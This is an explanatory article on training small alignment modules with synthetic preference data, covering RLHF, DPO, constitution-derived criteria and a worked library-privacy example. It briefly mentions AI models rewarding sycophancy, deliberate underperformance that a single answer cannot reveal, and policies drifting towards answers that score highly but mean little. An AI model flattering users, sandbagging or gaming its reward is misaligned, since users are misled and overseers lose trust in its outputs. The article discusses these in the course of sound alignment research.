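# Training small alignment modules for chosen values without large human preference datasets

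## Alignment modules and the labels they usually need

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one word fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and at that stage it continues a text rather than answering a question. Alignment is further training that moves its answers towards stated values, such as being helpful or avoiding insults. Developers usually align a model by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using many thousands of human judgements about which of two answers is better. An alignment module is a small trained part that moves the behaviour of a larger model, called the upstream model, towards stated values without changing that model's weights.

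Modules borrow most of their training methods from the usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and so does the problem of labels.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

The basic unit of data in RLHF is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used such pairs to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

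The team then trained a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

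Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a reward model gives a polite answer a score of 2 and a curt answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the polite answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training lowers the following loss, in which $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

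$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the labeller chose the polite answer, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller chose the curt one, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as hard. Lambert (2025) writes this loss as a single line of code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition September 2026), but loading and preparing the data is harder to engineer.

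The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the preferences of four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

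In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model it started from. The second term measures how far the two have diverged, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Without that term, training could push the language model towards answers unlike any the reward model was fitted to, where high scores mean little. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained with this method, to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and they preferred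 even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF in this form involves several models at once and a good deal of sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

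$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model, in words, takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it cheaply, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

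$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and the pairs and nothing else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

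At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-probability of the polite answer by 5 and lowers that of the curt answer by 5, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 1, and the implied preference is the same 73% as before.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as RLHF with a separate reward model on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also simpler and takes less compute. It still needs preference pairs, and running it on an upstream model requires access to that model's weights.

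### The cost of doing it again

A developer who has aligned one model cannot simply reuse the result for the next. Lambert says RLHF takes far more compute, data and time than plain imitation training. Part of the reason is that preference pairs compare answers from a particular model, and they become less informative about its current answers as it improves. Ouyang and colleagues therefore collected some of their comparisons on later versions of InstructGPT, and they say the cycle of collecting new comparisons, training a new reward model and training a new language model can continue indefinitely.

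Changing the values is also expensive because it can require new labels. A label records a choice that somebody made under particular instructions. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To train on the evaluation's priorities, the team would have needed new labels at least for the prompts on which the criteria conflict. Alignment can also damage a model's existing abilities. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public language benchmarks, a loss known as the "alignment tax", and the team recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

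Most groups cannot collect preference data in the volumes that alignment usually requires. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind six families of models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (two), Meta and Alibaba. Early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 preference pairs, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023.

Developers have since turned to synthetic data, meaning prompts, answers or labels that a model produces. Meta reported in 2024 that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data. It is harder to tell how far developers rely on synthetic preference labels, because the most recent reports in Chalkidis's survey no longer explain how their developers use human labels, or whether they use any. According to Lambert, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written example answers, since strong models now write better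 ones than most people can at scale. He finds the evidence on preference labels mixed, because academic studies rate synthetic labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories would probably not keep paying for human labels if a model could fully replace them, although habit and caution might explain some of the spending.

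### Separating alignment from the upstream model

Even with cheaper labels, every new model still has to be trained again. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed moving alignment out of the upstream model by training a small model once for a given set of values, then applying it to the answers of any upstream model that needs it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same idea in *Aligner* at about the same time.

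An alignment module can take several forms. A correction model, or aligner, reads a question and the upstream model's answer and writes a corrected answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) is a later variant that works sentence by sentence, copying what is good and rewriting the rest. An inspector is a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how well an answer meets one set of values, and developers can use the score to decide whether to correct the answer. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the upstream model's weights stay fixed. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Correction models and inspectors need only text, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Adapters and steering vectors require access to the model's internals.

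Why should a small model be able to improve the answers of a much larger one? Ngweta and colleagues offer a simple mathematical picture. They write the upstream model's internal representation of its answer as

$$\varphi(x) = f(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, T_k(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the content, which takes a large model to learn because it includes knowledge of the world, and each $T_k(x)$ is a style, with a weight $\theta_k$ for how strongly the model tends towards it. Alignment then means changing the weights on the styles. A module that receives $\varphi(x)$ as an input has only $T_k(x)$ to learn, which by assumption is simple. In an experiment with artificial data, 500 examples were enough to train the module, though far too few to learn the whole function. The data had the assumed structure built in, so the experiment illustrates the argument and cannot confirm it for real language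 models. The assumption is easy to accept for politeness. It is harder to accept for factual accuracy, where a small module may not know the fact that the upstream model got wrong.

Better evidence comes from moving one module between real models. Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter correction model and applied it to the answers of 11 upstream models without retraining it. By their measures, it raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%. The gains were uneven, and on one set of harmful questions it made the answers of Llama2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already aligned, 6.6% less helpful. They estimate that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of their module, and that aligning it with RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter upstream model, the ratios fall to 1.125 and 2.25. The training savings therefore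 depend on having a large upstream model or several upstream models, and they don't account for the compute needed to run a second model on each answer.

A separate module still needs training data, which Ngweta and colleagues name as the main obstacle because people might want to train for so many different values.

### What "without human preference data" can mean

Methods for training small alignment modules are often described as needing no human preference data. This description covers three situations, which differ in how much human judgement has already gone into the module.

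The strictest sense of "without large human preference datasets" is *no human labels at all*, and Ngweta and colleagues come close to it. They generated a little over 100,000 examples for each set of values with the base version of Falcon-40B, which had not had alignment training. No person compared or rated the answers, but people wrote the principles (for the ethical module, "care", "polite" and "fair", each with a short description), 20 types of question and five demonstrations. A demonstration contains a first answer, a critique of it and an aligned answer, so most of the five are in effect preference pairs made by hand. Testing also relied indirectly on human labels, since one of the two automatic evaluators was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human comparisons.

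*No new human labels* means that a team collects none itself and uses labels that others have collected. It can take them directly from a public dataset, such as the roughly 160,000 pairs that Anthropic released in 2022, or use them indirectly by having an already aligned model write or judge the examples. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which models tuned on human feedback produced new preference data, with a written rubric as the only further human guidance. It is easy to overlook that data generated with Llama2-70B-Chat is partly shaped by the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2, including judgements the team might have made differently. Ji and colleagues used that model and GPT-4 to revise answers for their training set, but they also employed human annotators for the revisions, so their module does not meet even this looser definition.

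With *few human labels*, a judge (a language model prompted to compare or score answers) labels most of the data and people label a small sample. Judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models like themselves. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a few human labels to a large pool of automatic ones does not generally correct these faults, and that the human sample is more useful for estimating the judge's error so that training can subtract it.

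In all three situations, somebody still decides what counts as a better answer. Even with ordinary human labels, that person was often not the labeller. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" in the data, while managers or clients choose which values take priority. Labellers still had room to interpret, however. Chalkidis recounts that in Anthropic's early work, the developers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A team without labellers has to settle the doubtful cases in its written principles and examples. Otherwise, the outcome will depend on how the generating model was trained.

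## Writing the values down

Suppose a public library wants a language model to answer readers' questions on its website. The librarians want the service to protect readers' privacy, admit uncertainty and treat contested questions evenly. They have a confidentiality policy, a part-time programmer and no budget for labellers, so they plan to train a small correction model on synthetic data.

Three wishes are not enough to produce that data. The values must be described in enough detail for the generating model to write a good and a bad answer to the same question, and for the judge to tell the two apart. If "protect privacy" is too vague for that, the models will still produce thousands of examples, and the module will learn the models' interpretations of the phrase.

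Developers have obtained such texts by writing a few principles for a single value, splitting a long constitution into separately scored criteria, extracting values from an organisation's existing documents, or asking the public.

### A few principles for one value

Ngweta and colleagues' ethical aligner needed only "care", "polite" and "fair", each with a short description. A team can write such a list in an afternoon, revise it the next day, and fit it easily into every prompt. Limiting each module to one value also limits contradictions within its list.

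*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used an even shorter statement of values. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using written principles. In this experiment, the principles were different wordings of one instruction to the judging model, which was to prefer answers that benefit humanity. The researchers picked one wording at random for each comparison. They chose the wordings "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to improve them, so the experiment cannot show how much the results depend on the wording.

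For the library, a word like "fair" has at least two reasonable meanings. When a reader asks about a proposed bypass road, a fair answer could give supporters and opponents equal space, or it could give each claim space according to the strength of its evidence. The generating model will probably use one meaning throughout the data, and the module will then learn that meaning whether or not the librarians intended it. Five demonstrations help, but they cover few of the questions that readers will ask.

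### Criteria drawn from a long constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 items, each describing one behaviour that a judge can score separately. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first version of the items. It divided the constitution among several copies of itself, which looked for specific behaviours in their sections. For each behaviour, they cited the source passage and wrote a definition, a scale with every level described, and notes for the grader.

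The team then revised the items to meet four requirements. The set should cover a broad range of behaviour, since rewarding one behaviour can change unscored ones. Each item should describe a single behaviour. A higher score should always mean more of that behaviour. A grader should be able to score each item from the information available, including when the behaviour is irrelevant to the conversation.

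An item on political balance failed these tests. A single balance score gives the same result for an answer that develops both sides and an answer that develops neither. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with separate items for how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. They also scored overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately, because on a single scale the best score would lie in the middle. They dropped deliberate underperformance because nobody can detect it in one answer without knowing what the model can do.

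Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, needed a different kind of test because a grader cannot tell from praise alone whether it is deserved. The grader therefore removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether its verdict differs from the original.

To find unclear wording, the team had a small model score the same answers repeatedly and looked for items whose scores varied. Other models rewrote those items, and the team tested the new wording on fresh answers. The process still used human labels, because the answers came from Anthropic's public preference data. One check was whether the score difference between the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected kept the same direction after a rewrite.

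One result shows why the extra work can be worthwhile. Gaebler and colleagues gave three models the same full constitution, asked each to rank answers by it, and then estimated how much weight each model had put on every item. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, Gemma 3 12B rewarded it, Qwen3 14B was close to neutral and GPT-OSS 20B penalised it. Because sycophancy had its own item, the team could see the unwanted reward and reverse it.

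A library doesn't need 329 items. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 in their experiments. They kept items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to one answer in ten, plus the items they wanted to adjust. That rule saves money, but it is risky for small teams. A serious breach of privacy may occur in one answer in a thousand, and an item for it would fail the test unless somebody wrote prompts to provoke the breach. The team also can't directly control behaviour that no item describes.

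### Values from an organisation's own documents

Many organisations have already written down their values, though not for a language model. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) used IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines, which mix rules with short stories about decisions at work, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Software split the guidelines into 78 passages and the declaration into 38. A large model then picked out the passages that contained values and wrote questions about them, each with one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it.

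The guidelines yielded about 164,000 preference pairs, or more than 2,000 per passage, and the declaration about 76,000. The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct itself on these pairs and on synthetic questions and answers, but the same data could train a separate module. In comparisons with the other methods, a judge model preferred the trained model 61.5% of the time for the guidelines and 64.0% for the declaration. A version that was trained on the raw text and could look up a relevant passage before answering won 52.4% and 49.7%.

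The comparison suggests that questions and answers teach a document's values better than its bare text does. It is weaker evidence on whether those values are the right ones. Padhi and colleagues considered human studies infeasible, and the same process produced both the training data and the test's questions and reference answers. A model could therefore score well by reproducing the generating model's reading of the guidelines, even if no one at IBM would agree with that reading.

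Padhi and colleagues wrote the prompt templates and had to choose a keyword for each document, "policies" for IBM's and "rights" for the declaration. They still describe the process as free of human intervention, though they say the quality of the data depends heavily on the guiding principles in the templates.

The library's confidentiality policy would be a good source for the privacy value, since the staff are already accountable for following it. But an old policy can contain rules that nobody follows any more. The library's policy probably covers borrowing records in detail but not how a chatbot should express doubt, so the librarians would need other sources for the other two values.

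### Principles from the public

An organisation that serves everyone may not want its staff alone to choose the values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how the chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers used these to write a constitution of 75 clauses.

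That is about 38 votes per participant and 34 per statement, so on average about 3% of the participants judged any given statement. Voting on a sentence is much quicker than ranking several full answers, and a developer can apply the resulting clauses to any upstream model. Participants judged principles instead of answers, and a model still had to apply those principles.

The developers of Apertus, an open family of language models from Switzerland, wrote their principles first and then asked people whether they approved. Their Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles. Respondents rated the extent to which chatbots should follow each one when dealing with people, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and ranked the articles by importance. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 185 people.

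Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, report approval as the share of "yes" answers after leaving out everyone who was neutral or unsure. It ranges from 92.6% to 99.4%:

| Article of the Charter | "Definitely yes" | Neutral or unsure | Approval without neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 75.2% | 6.5% | 99.4% |
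| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Preventing harm | 91.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 5.9% | 97.5% |
| Human agency | 70.2% | 6.0% | 96.7% |
| Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6% | 5.5% | 96.4% |
| AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 8.2% | 95.8% |
| Respectful communication | 70.3% | 4.9% | 95.4% |
| Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 7.6% | 94.9% |
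| Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 9.7% | 93.6% |
| Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 6.0% | 92.6% |

The report gives an average of 97.3%, but its 11 figures average 96.4%. By either average, hardly anyone objected. The team then had a judge model score answers on controversial topics against the Charter.

Approval this high does not help a developer choose between principles, because almost nobody opposes preventing harm or communicating respectfully. The importance rankings are more informative. Respondents ranked the article on resolving value conflicts relatively low, although it is the one a judge would need when two other articles conflict.

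*Beyond Preferences* (2026) used a more demanding survey to compare two constitutions generated by algorithms. Of 101 participants, 51 read both texts in full and said which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI across the US population. The others rated single principles on criteria including clarity, fairness and feasibility. A library could ask both kinds of question, because a reader may want recommendations based on past loans but think the service shouldn't make them for everyone, and a popular principle may be too unclear to apply.

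### The choices that principles leave open

In all four approaches, a person or a model has to apply the text to particular answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the room for choice at this step "alignment discretion" and compares it with the discretion of judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. But courts build up precedents that others can review and correct, while a preference label records a choice without the reason for it.

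To measure discretion, they ask of each principle $c$ which of two answers follows it better. The result, $\mathrm{Pref}_c$, is 1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 if the principle favours neither. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three cases, which the library's values can illustrate:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. A reader asks when a branch will reopen. One answer invents a date, and the other says that the library has not announced one. Admitting uncertainty favours the honest answer, and the other two principles are silent.
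- Conflict: two principles favour different answers. On the bypass road, one answer gives both camps equal space, and the other adds that the evidence for one claim is thin. Evenness may favour the former and candour about uncertainty the latter.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, as with two wordings of the opening hours.

Only consensus settles the label. When an annotator $a$, human or model, goes against a consensus, Buyl and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, and they measure how often this happens:

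$$\mathrm{DA}_C(a) = \Pr\big(\exists\, c \in C:\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \times \mathrm{Pref}_c = -1 \;\big|\; \text{consensus},\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of principles and $\mathrm{Pref}_a$ is the annotator's choice. The product is −1 when the annotator and a principle favour different answers.

They applied the measure to two public datasets of human preferences, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. For principles they took the 21 statements that had seeded the public vote on the collective constitution, and GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The rates of arbitrary choice differed widely:

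| Annotator | Anthropic data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model trained on the labels (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% |

The human figures make the labellers look worse than they were, because they had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o judged what the consensus was. GPT-4o's near-perfect score mostly shows that it agreed with itself. The results for the two small models are more worrying for a team on a low budget. Llama-3 8B went against the consensus about half the time on one dataset, as a coin toss would, and more often on the other. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer small ones may do better, but a team should test a model before letting it apply the team's principles.

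Writing more principles still leaves room for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that an added principle can settle some pairs on which the others were indifferent, but it may also conflict with them. Making a principle more specific reduces conflict, but the principle then applies to fewer pairs, so indifference rises. Constitutional AI avoids the problem during training by drawing one principle at random for each comparison, so the draw determines which of the conflicting principles is applied.

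A team can at least check how much its written values leave undecided. Sorting pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference takes no human labels, so the librarians could do it on a few hundred generated pairs before training anything. Many conflicts would mean they need to set priorities among their values, a problem that recurs whenever one module serves several values. Many indifferent pairs would mean the generating model's tendencies are filling gaps in the written values.

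Another remedy is to add decided cases, which show how a principle applies where its wording is unclear. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a University of Washington project, with funding from OpenAI, that aligns models to cases that experts have evaluated. The approach is modelled on legal theory. Experts' time is expensive, but deciding a few dozen hard cases takes far less of it than producing thousands of preference labels.

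### Approval without an opinion

High approval may also be weaker evidence of what people value than it seems. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

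Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in data on chatbots. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version of the request a rating of 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

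They extend the argument to constitutions, since people readily endorse abstract principles they have never had to consider. These measurements concern ratings of answers and requests, so applying the argument to principles relies on analogy. The analogy is plausible because a principle gives people even less to react to than a concrete answer does. One person may also take a word such as "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their meaning so consistently that repeating the question does not reveal the difference.

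Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's answers stay consistent when a question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order, and across several questions about the same value. A team could run the same checks on principles, starting with the wording. For example, the librarians could ask some readers whether the service should tell parents what their children have borrowed, and later ask the same readers whether it should keep children's borrowing private from their parents. Anyone who says yes to both has no settled view that the library could write down.

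### Rewriting one principle for the library

The librarians' first draft reads, "The service respects readers' privacy." Suppose a reader wants the title of a book his neighbour recommended, so he asks what the neighbour has borrowed. The service might answer, "I can't tell you which books he has, but he has been reading a lot about bankruptcy." This answer sounds discreet because it withholds the titles, so a judge working from the first draft might well approve it.

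The four requirements of Gaebler and colleagues suggest splitting the principle into criteria like these, where a higher score is always worse:

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another person's use of the library | Reveals nothing, or the question does not arise | Confirms or hints that a record exists | Gives a title, subject, date or visit |
| Asks for personal details that the task does not need | Asks for none | Asks, but helps anyway | Refuses to help without them |
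| Speculates about the reader's private life | Keeps to the question | Hints at a guess | States a guess as fact |
| Refuses on privacy grounds without good reason | Helps, or has good reason to refuse | Helps only in part | Refuses outright |

The answer about the neighbour now scores 2 on the first row because it reveals a subject. The last row covers the opposite fault, refusing needlessly. Without it, training could favour a service that refuses to recommend a biography because the person it is about is still alive.

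Each criterion also needs its source and notes for the grader. For the first row, the source would be the clause on borrowing records in the library's policy. The notes would explain that readers may see their own records once they have logged in, so the grader must know whether the reader has logged in. The librarians would leave out the criterion "does not store readers' questions". It matters for privacy, but it depends on the website's software, and no grader can see it in an answer.

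Some cases will still be hard. For example, a father logged in to his nine-year-old's account might ask which books are overdue so that he can return them. The first criterion favours withholding the titles, but giving them to him would be helpful. The librarians might decide that a parent can see the overdue titles on a young child's account but not the rest of the borrowing history, because the parent is responsible for returning the books. They would then add the case, their decision and the reason to the notes, so that both the generating model and the judge can use them.

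## Generating prompts and contrasting answers

The librarians now have four criteria for privacy and a decision on one hard case. To train a correction model, they also need thousands of examples, each with a question, a flawed answer and a better one. The enquiry desk's email archive contains real questions, but few are about privacy, and those few include readers' personal details. So a language model will have to write most of the examples.

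### From 20 questions to 100,000 examples

Ngweta and colleagues started from a 2023 procedure by Sun and colleagues that breaks each question into a type and a topic. They wrote 20 combinations by hand, each with a sample question. For the type "questions that require giving advice" and the topic "disability", the sample question was what to do after seeing an interview panel discriminate against a candidate. Other questions were harmless, such as a request for the chemical formula of water.

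They then used their generator, Falcon-40B, to produce more topics. In each prompt, they gave it a question type and the 20 handwritten topics, and asked for ten new topics of up to three words that fitted the type and repeated as few words as possible. They used a second prompt to generate questions from the types and topics, 20 at a time, with the handwritten questions and earlier generated ones as examples. They asked for single-sentence questions that a model might answer in a rude, discriminatory or otherwise unfair way.

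The answers came from a third prompt. As a base model, Falcon-40B could only continue a text, so the team gave it an unfinished document. The document began with the principles, followed by five demonstrations, each with a question, a first answer, a critique and a corrected answer. It ended with a new question. Falcon-40B continued the pattern by writing a first answer, a critique and a correction. Its first answer was likely to be flawed because most of the first answers in the demonstrations were. The software stopped the model when it began another question.

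By repeating these steps, the team generated about 100,000 examples for each of three sets of values, which it called ethical, factuality and helpful. The training data included the question and both answers but not the critique. To change the value, a team replaces the principles and demonstrations and keeps the rest of the process the same. Ngweta and colleagues add that some values may also need different question prompts. The library's privacy principle surely does, because questions designed to provoke rudeness or discrimination would seldom lead a model to reveal what somebody has borrowed.

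One of the five demonstrations leaves a good answer unchanged. In the ethical set, the question is what colour the sky is, the first answer is "Blue", the critique reports no fault, and the corrected answer is "Blue" again. Ngweta and colleagues don't explain this choice, but they probably made it because the generator copies the pattern in its demonstrations. If all five contained a faulty answer, the generator would criticise every answer, and a correction model trained on the results would rewrite good answers too. Their factuality prompt has seven demonstrations, of which three include a favourable critique of the first answer. Two of those three still reword the answer, which may teach needless editing.

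The colour of the sky is an easy case because nobody would expect the answer to break a principle. The librarians would learn more from a borderline case, such as a logged-in reader asking which of her books are due back. The service's answer contains borrowing records but breaches nothing. If every demonstration that mentions a loan were a breach, the generator might treat any mention of a loan as one. Unchanged answers are a problem for an inspector, though, because it learns from the same data with first answers labelled 0 and corrected answers labelled 1. An unchanged answer would carry both labels, so a team should leave these pairs out of the inspector's training set.

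Since five demonstrations shape 100,000 examples, a small oversight in one demonstration can spread to many examples. In another ethical demonstration, somebody asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York. The first answer swears at the person, and the corrected one politely suggests a navigation app. Neither gives a route, so the pair can only teach tone. In a demonstration from the helpful set, somebody asks whether all Christians are hypocrites. The first answer is a refusal, and the corrected answer is that some are, "because they rarely practice what they preach". That is more helpful than a refusal, but it is hard to reconcile with the ethical set's principle of fairness.

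### A complete example for the library

For the privacy principle, the librarians would choose question types in which a reader wants to know something about somebody else. The first of their four criteria, with its notes, would stand at the top of the answer prompt. One finished example might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question type | Questions about a friend or relative |
| Topic | Birthday present |
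| Question | My sister's birthday is next week. Which books has she reserved, so that I don't buy her the same ones? |
| First answer | She has reserved two books on growing roses, so I would choose something else. |
| Critique | The answer reveals the subject of another reader's reservations, which scores 2 on the first criterion. Correct it without confirming that she has any reservations, and still help with the present. |
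| Corrected answer | I can't share anything about another reader's account, including whether she has reserved any books. You could ask the shop for a gift receipt, so that she can exchange the book if she already has it. If you tell me what she likes to read, I can suggest some titles. |

A bare refusal would also have satisfied the first criterion, so the critique calls for help with the gift so that the module does not learn only to refuse. The question gives a sympathetic reason for wanting the information because an upstream model is probably more likely to reveal something to a kind brother than to someone who is obviously snooping.

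The first answer in this example is invented, but the finished module will read real answers from an upstream model, which may fail in subtler ways. Ngweta and colleagues note that their answer prompt can also correct another model's answer. They decided against using it that way in a running service because the large generator would have to process every answer. The librarians could still do so while preparing their data, by collecting the upstream model's ordinary answers to the generated questions and having the generator criticise and correct them.

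### Answers whose order is known in advance

This recipe treats the corrected answer as the better one because the generator wrote it to improve on the first. Other methods also rank answers by how each was produced, so no judge has to compare them.

The simplest method, which Yang and colleagues introduced as RLCD in 2023, is to give one model two opposite instructions. One prompt might request an inoffensive answer and the other an offensive one, and the answer to the first prompt counts as better. The models of that time are long out of date, but researchers still often compare other methods with RLCD. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with pairs of ordinary answers that a judge had labelled. Across four small reward models and three tasks, training on RLCD's pairs gave the more accurate reward model in all 12 combinations.

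Another early method ranked answers by the models that produced them. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a larger model with more and better demonstrations usually writes a better answer. They had five versions of the base model LLaMA answer each of about 10,000 questions. They then ranked the answers by this assumption, placing a 30-billion-parameter model with carefully written demonstrations first and a 7-billion-parameter model with a single demonstration last. Filtering left 13,687 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs predicted 65.2% of human choices in part of Anthropic's data, compared with 71.8% for one trained on 43,835 human-labelled pairs.

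Kim and colleagues used the reward model to train a chatbot called ALMoST. In their preprint, GPT-4 preferred it to three larger open models about 75% of the time on average. In the published version, human evaluators preferred it less often, choosing it over two of those model families, Alpaca and Dolly-v2, in 55.0% and 58.5% of comparisons respectively. The two tests may have used different model sizes, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

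ALMoST's rule concerns general quality, which limits its use for a single value. A larger model may write a fuller, more fluent answer about the sister's reservations than a smaller one, and the rule would then label the worse breach of privacy as the better answer.

RMBoost, a method proposed by Shen and colleagues, sets the preference label before generating the second answer. A model first writes one answer. RMBoost then sets whether the second should be better or worse, and gives the model the first answer, that label and a list of aspects such as accuracy and coverage. The model selects a few aspects and changes the answer in those respects. In one example, the answer summarizes a post about a family whose car broke down. The family had called their breakdown service, but a police officer made them use an expensive towing company instead. The worse summary closely resembles the original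 but omits the call to the breakdown service, so the reader no longer sees why the family felt cheated.

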